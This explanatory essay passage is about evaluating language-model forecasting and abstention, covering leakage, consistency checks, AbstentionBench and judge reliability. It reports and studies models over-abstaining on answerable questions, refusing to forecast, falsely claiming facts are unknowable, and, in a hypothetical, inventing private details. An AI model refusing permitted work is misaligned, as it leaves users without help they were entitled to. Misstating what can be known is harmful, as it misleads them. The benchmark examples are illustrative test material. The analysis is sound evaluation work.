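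*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds three defences to the date filter: a language model that screens the results for leaks, date limits on the system's other tools, and a block on sites that give the answers. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen archive of old pages instead.

**Choice of questions.** Suppose a tester in 2025 takes a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", because it now has an answer. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have been settled by 2025 only if the answer was no. A model that knows the test date can work out the answer without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found this fault in at least 3.8% of one published question set and at least 10% of another. A tester can avoid it by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the test date.

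Questions that a program writes from later news stories have a related fault. One was whether someone would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a Detroit street, and hardly anyone would ask that unless it had happened.

### How much a small leak matters

A faint memory of an outcome can distort a score badly. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, suppose that leakage moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from the honest probability to the outcome. The remaining error is then 1 − *w* times as large, and the Brier score squares it, so leakage removes this share of the honest score:

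1 − (1 − *w*)²

If a model would have given a 40% forecast without leaked information, and the event happened, its Brier score would have been 0.36. If the leak moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. That is three quarters of the improvement the model would get from a forecast of 100%.

In one test, researchers trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, except that one copy's documents included the outcomes of the questions. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063. The gain was largest on the questions that the model would otherwise have got most wrong.

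Testers usually look for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison can't identify leakage. They gave five leading models only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an outcome. Four still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. A model's training data is more informative about events soon after its cutoff than about those a year later, so its scores fall in much the same way as they would if it had memorised the earlier outcomes.

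A sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the cutoff is better evidence of a leak, because a model's knowledge should otherwise fade gradually. The researchers found a drop of 0.078 on the Brier scale at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025, though only 60 questions fell before the cutoff. They found no significant drop at the cutoffs of three other leading models, but the test could have missed drops smaller than about 0.05.

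### Checking that forecasts agree

A tester can check whether a model's forecasts obey the rules of probability without waiting to see what happens. For example, "A or B" can never be less likely than A alone. If, in separate conversations, a model gives the Republicans a 40% chance of winning the presidency in 2028 and a 35% chance of winning the presidency or the Senate, its forecasts are inconsistent.

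A bettor who trusts both numbers would pay £40 for a ticket that pays £100 if the Republicans win the presidency. They would also sell, for £35, a ticket that pays £100 if the Republicans win either.

| Outcome | Received | Paid out | Result, including the £5 difference in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans win the presidency | £100 | £100 | −£5 |
| They win only the Senate | £0 | £100 | −£105 |
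| They win neither | £0 | £0 | −£5 |

The bettor loses in every case. At least one of the two forecasts must be wrong, though the check can't tell us which.

Real models make similar mistakes. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about share prices. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two ranges that didn't overlap, but 81.67% to the two combined, instead of their sum, 78.33%. If tickets paying £100 were priced at those probabilities, someone who bought one on each range and sold one on the combination would make £3.34 whatever the share price did.

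A trader could guarantee an average profit this way of about 0.2% of the amount staked with the most coherent model and 20% with the least coherent. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). Adding a news headline to the question made one model's forecasts noticeably less coherent.

Answers that agree with one another can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten rules and noted that always saying 50% satisfies several of them. The rules also differ in how well they predict accuracy. On one set of questions, violations of a rule about conditional probabilities had a correlation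 of 0.92 with models' Brier scores, while the correlation for the "A or B" rule was 0.14. On another set, the "A or B" correlation was −0.24. So a violation of the "A or B" rule reveals an error, but counting such violations is a poor way to rank forecasters.

Making forecasts consistent with each other doesn't necessarily make them more accurate either. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search. When they asked a language model with no special training to reconcile its forecasts, every inconsistency disappeared but the Brier score got 4.0% worse. A model they trained to weigh the forecaster's reasoning improved the score by 9.3% and removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. Making forecasts more accurate seems to improve their consistency more dependably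 than the reverse. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), one group that trained a model on real outcomes found that its forecasts also became more coherent, although the training didn't target coherence.

Consistency checks are most useful for distant questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, and a developer can run them today.

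### What AbstentionBench found

Tests of abstention need only a label for each question showing whether a model should answer it, not the question's outcome. The broadest such test, AbstentionBench, combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions alongside answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues used it to test 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

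| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (the same model after reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B (the same model after reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |

Models did well on questions whose answers nobody knows, and were near perfect on one small set of them. They did worse on questions with false premises, matters of opinion and questions with missing details. On medical questions without the patient's details, recall was close to zero. Size made little difference. The largest Llama model, with about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest, abstained only slightly more often.

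The best-known result is that reasoning training lowered recall by 24% on average. The table shows that this means 24 percentage points, the average of falls of 28 and 20. The drop is large, but it comes from only two models. The test may also have contributed, because the researchers ended each model's reasoning by inserting the words "Final Answer", which may prompt a definite reply. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, did about as well as ordinary models. In the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each training stage, the stage that rewards checkable answers lowered recall by only one or two points.

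The researchers also found more doubt in the models' reasoning than in their final answers. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall for both reasoning and ordinary models.

### How far to trust the judge

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not. Its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample of about 150 replies, so its true accuracy could plausibly be between 83% and 93%.

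The published figures imply that the judge misses about 17% of abstentions and wrongly counts about 9% of other replies as abstentions. A model that really abstained on 70% of the questions would be recorded as abstaining on about 61%, and one that abstained on 40% would be recorded at about 38%. These errors make models look more alike than they are, as long as the judge's error rates are the same for every model. The error rates of the program that sorted replies for EHQ-3000 differed between models.

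The judge's instructions also included each question's label, with a warning that the label might be wrong. If the label indicates that the model should have abstained, the judge may be more likely to classify an unclear reply as an abstention.

Scores from different judges are hard to compare. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses similar instructions but leaves out the label and adds "making assumptions" to the signs of abstaining. If a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog without mentioning its weight, one judge might count "Assuming your dog weighs 10 kg, give it 50 mg" as abstaining, while the other might count it as answering.

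### Newer models

Tests of more recent models suggest that they differ far more in their willingness to abstain than in their ability to tell when they should. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports results from October for eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question appeared once with the right option and once with a wrong option in its place.

| Models | Abstained when the right option was there |
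|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra and Sol | 0.0% and 0.2% |
| Gemini models | 6.0% to 6.4% |
| Claude models | 36.1% to 48.5% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% |

Removing the right option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically clear for two models, ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points). ChatGPT Astra would score about 74% on a test with only unanswerable questions, but that test would not show that it also abstained on most of the answerable ones. Some of those abstentions may have been sensible, since a model that can't identify the answer should abstain whether or not it is listed.

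The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a more forceful instruction to abstain raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's abstention rate on unanswerable image questions from 1.2% to 41.7%. Its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 60.7% to 59.7%.

A model that abstains when it should can also abstain too often on answerable questions. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) tested models on questions about supplied documents. Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction between sources and abstained, while many other models relied on a single source. But it also abstained on 26% of the answerable questions, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.

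### Why one abstention score misleads

AbstentionBench treats abstaining as the correct response to questions about the future, so its judge would probably fail "The Republicans have about a 40% chance", a direct answer with no disclaimer. The judge would probably pass both "It's hard to be sure, but perhaps 40%" and "Nobody can know".

"Nobody can know" would pass even for the November 2026 election, where it is false, if the model's training ended in June.

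Kirichenko and colleagues report that models rarely decline to answer questions they should answer. But this error can't be detected from their labels on questions about the future, so the models' good results on questions whose answers nobody knows may include many refusals to give a useful forecast.

### A better test

A fairer test would pair each question with a similar one that the model should answer, and would specify what a good reply contains:

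| Kind | Question | Matched question | A good reply to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown to the model | The village's population in 1871 | The same, with the census table in the prompt | Admits that the model lacks the figure and suggests where to find it |
| About the future | Who will win in 2028? | Will 2028 be a leap year? | Gives a probability and the reasons for it |
| Unknowable in principle | Birds in flight at noon on 1 June 1500 | Ships in Columbus's fleet of 1492 | Explains that nobody counted and offers a rough range |
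| Private fact | The dentist's breakfast | The same, after the user has mentioned it | Points out that only the dentist or a companion could say |

A model that declines everything would then fail half the test. The tester should mark the stated reason separately from the decision to abstain. *Abstain-R1* (2026) does this for explanations that follow a refusal, and notes that earlier test sets lack the annotations needed to do so. For forecasts, the tester can first mark whether the reply gives a probability and a basis for it, then calculate a Brier score when the events resolve.

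The test should also ask the same question under different dates. Take "Which party wins the US House in the 2026 elections?", put to models without a search tool:

| Date in the system prompt | Model's cutoff | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2026 | June 2026 | A forecast |
| 5 December 2026 | June 2026 | The vote has taken place, and any news site has the result |
| 5 December 2027 | June 2027 | The Democrats |

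Asai and colleagues built a similar test from 900 historical events, asking about each event under ten pretend knowledge cutoffs. With a plain instruction, Llama 3.3 70B kept to the cutoff 75% of the time when it was nine years before the event, but 67% of the time when it was in the same year as the event. A test with a single cutoff date would not have shown this difference.

Finally, labels should expire. Each one needs the date of its last check and a date after which the test drops the question until someone checks it again. The label "about the future" for the House question should expire on election day. An open problem in mathematics might need a new check every month, while the label for the birds could last for years. Some answers to AbstentionBench's questions on current affairs changed in late 2024. A model trained in 2026 has probably learned many of the new answers, and without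 expiry dates the old labels would penalise it for giving them.

### Two models with the same total

In a hypothetical test, two models without search tools each answer 100 questions, 25 of each kind. The tester counts how often each model abstains and how often it gives a good reply. For simplicity, this example leaves out the matched questions.

| Kind | Model A abstains | Model A replies well | Model B abstains | Model B replies well |
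|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown to the model | 25 | 10 | 23 | 23 |
| About the future | 20 | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Unknowable in principle | 24 | 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Private fact | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 94 | 64 | 42 | 64 |

A looks more than twice as good as B on abstention alone, but they tie on good replies. Users would notice differences that don't appear in either total. A refuses to forecast 20 of the 25 future events, and in 15 cases it claims that nobody knows a fact that anyone could look up. B handles both of those kinds of question very well, but it invents 14 figures that no one could have and 17 details about people's private lives.

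A hotel should choose model A for its front desk, and an analyst who wants forecasts should choose model B. If the tester took off a point for every invented private detail, B's total would fall to 47. No set of weights suits every user, so the tester should publish the four scores separately.

Twenty-five questions of each kind are enough to show differences as large as these, but not small ones. When two models each answer about half the questions well, a gap of fewer than seven good replies could easily be due to chance.
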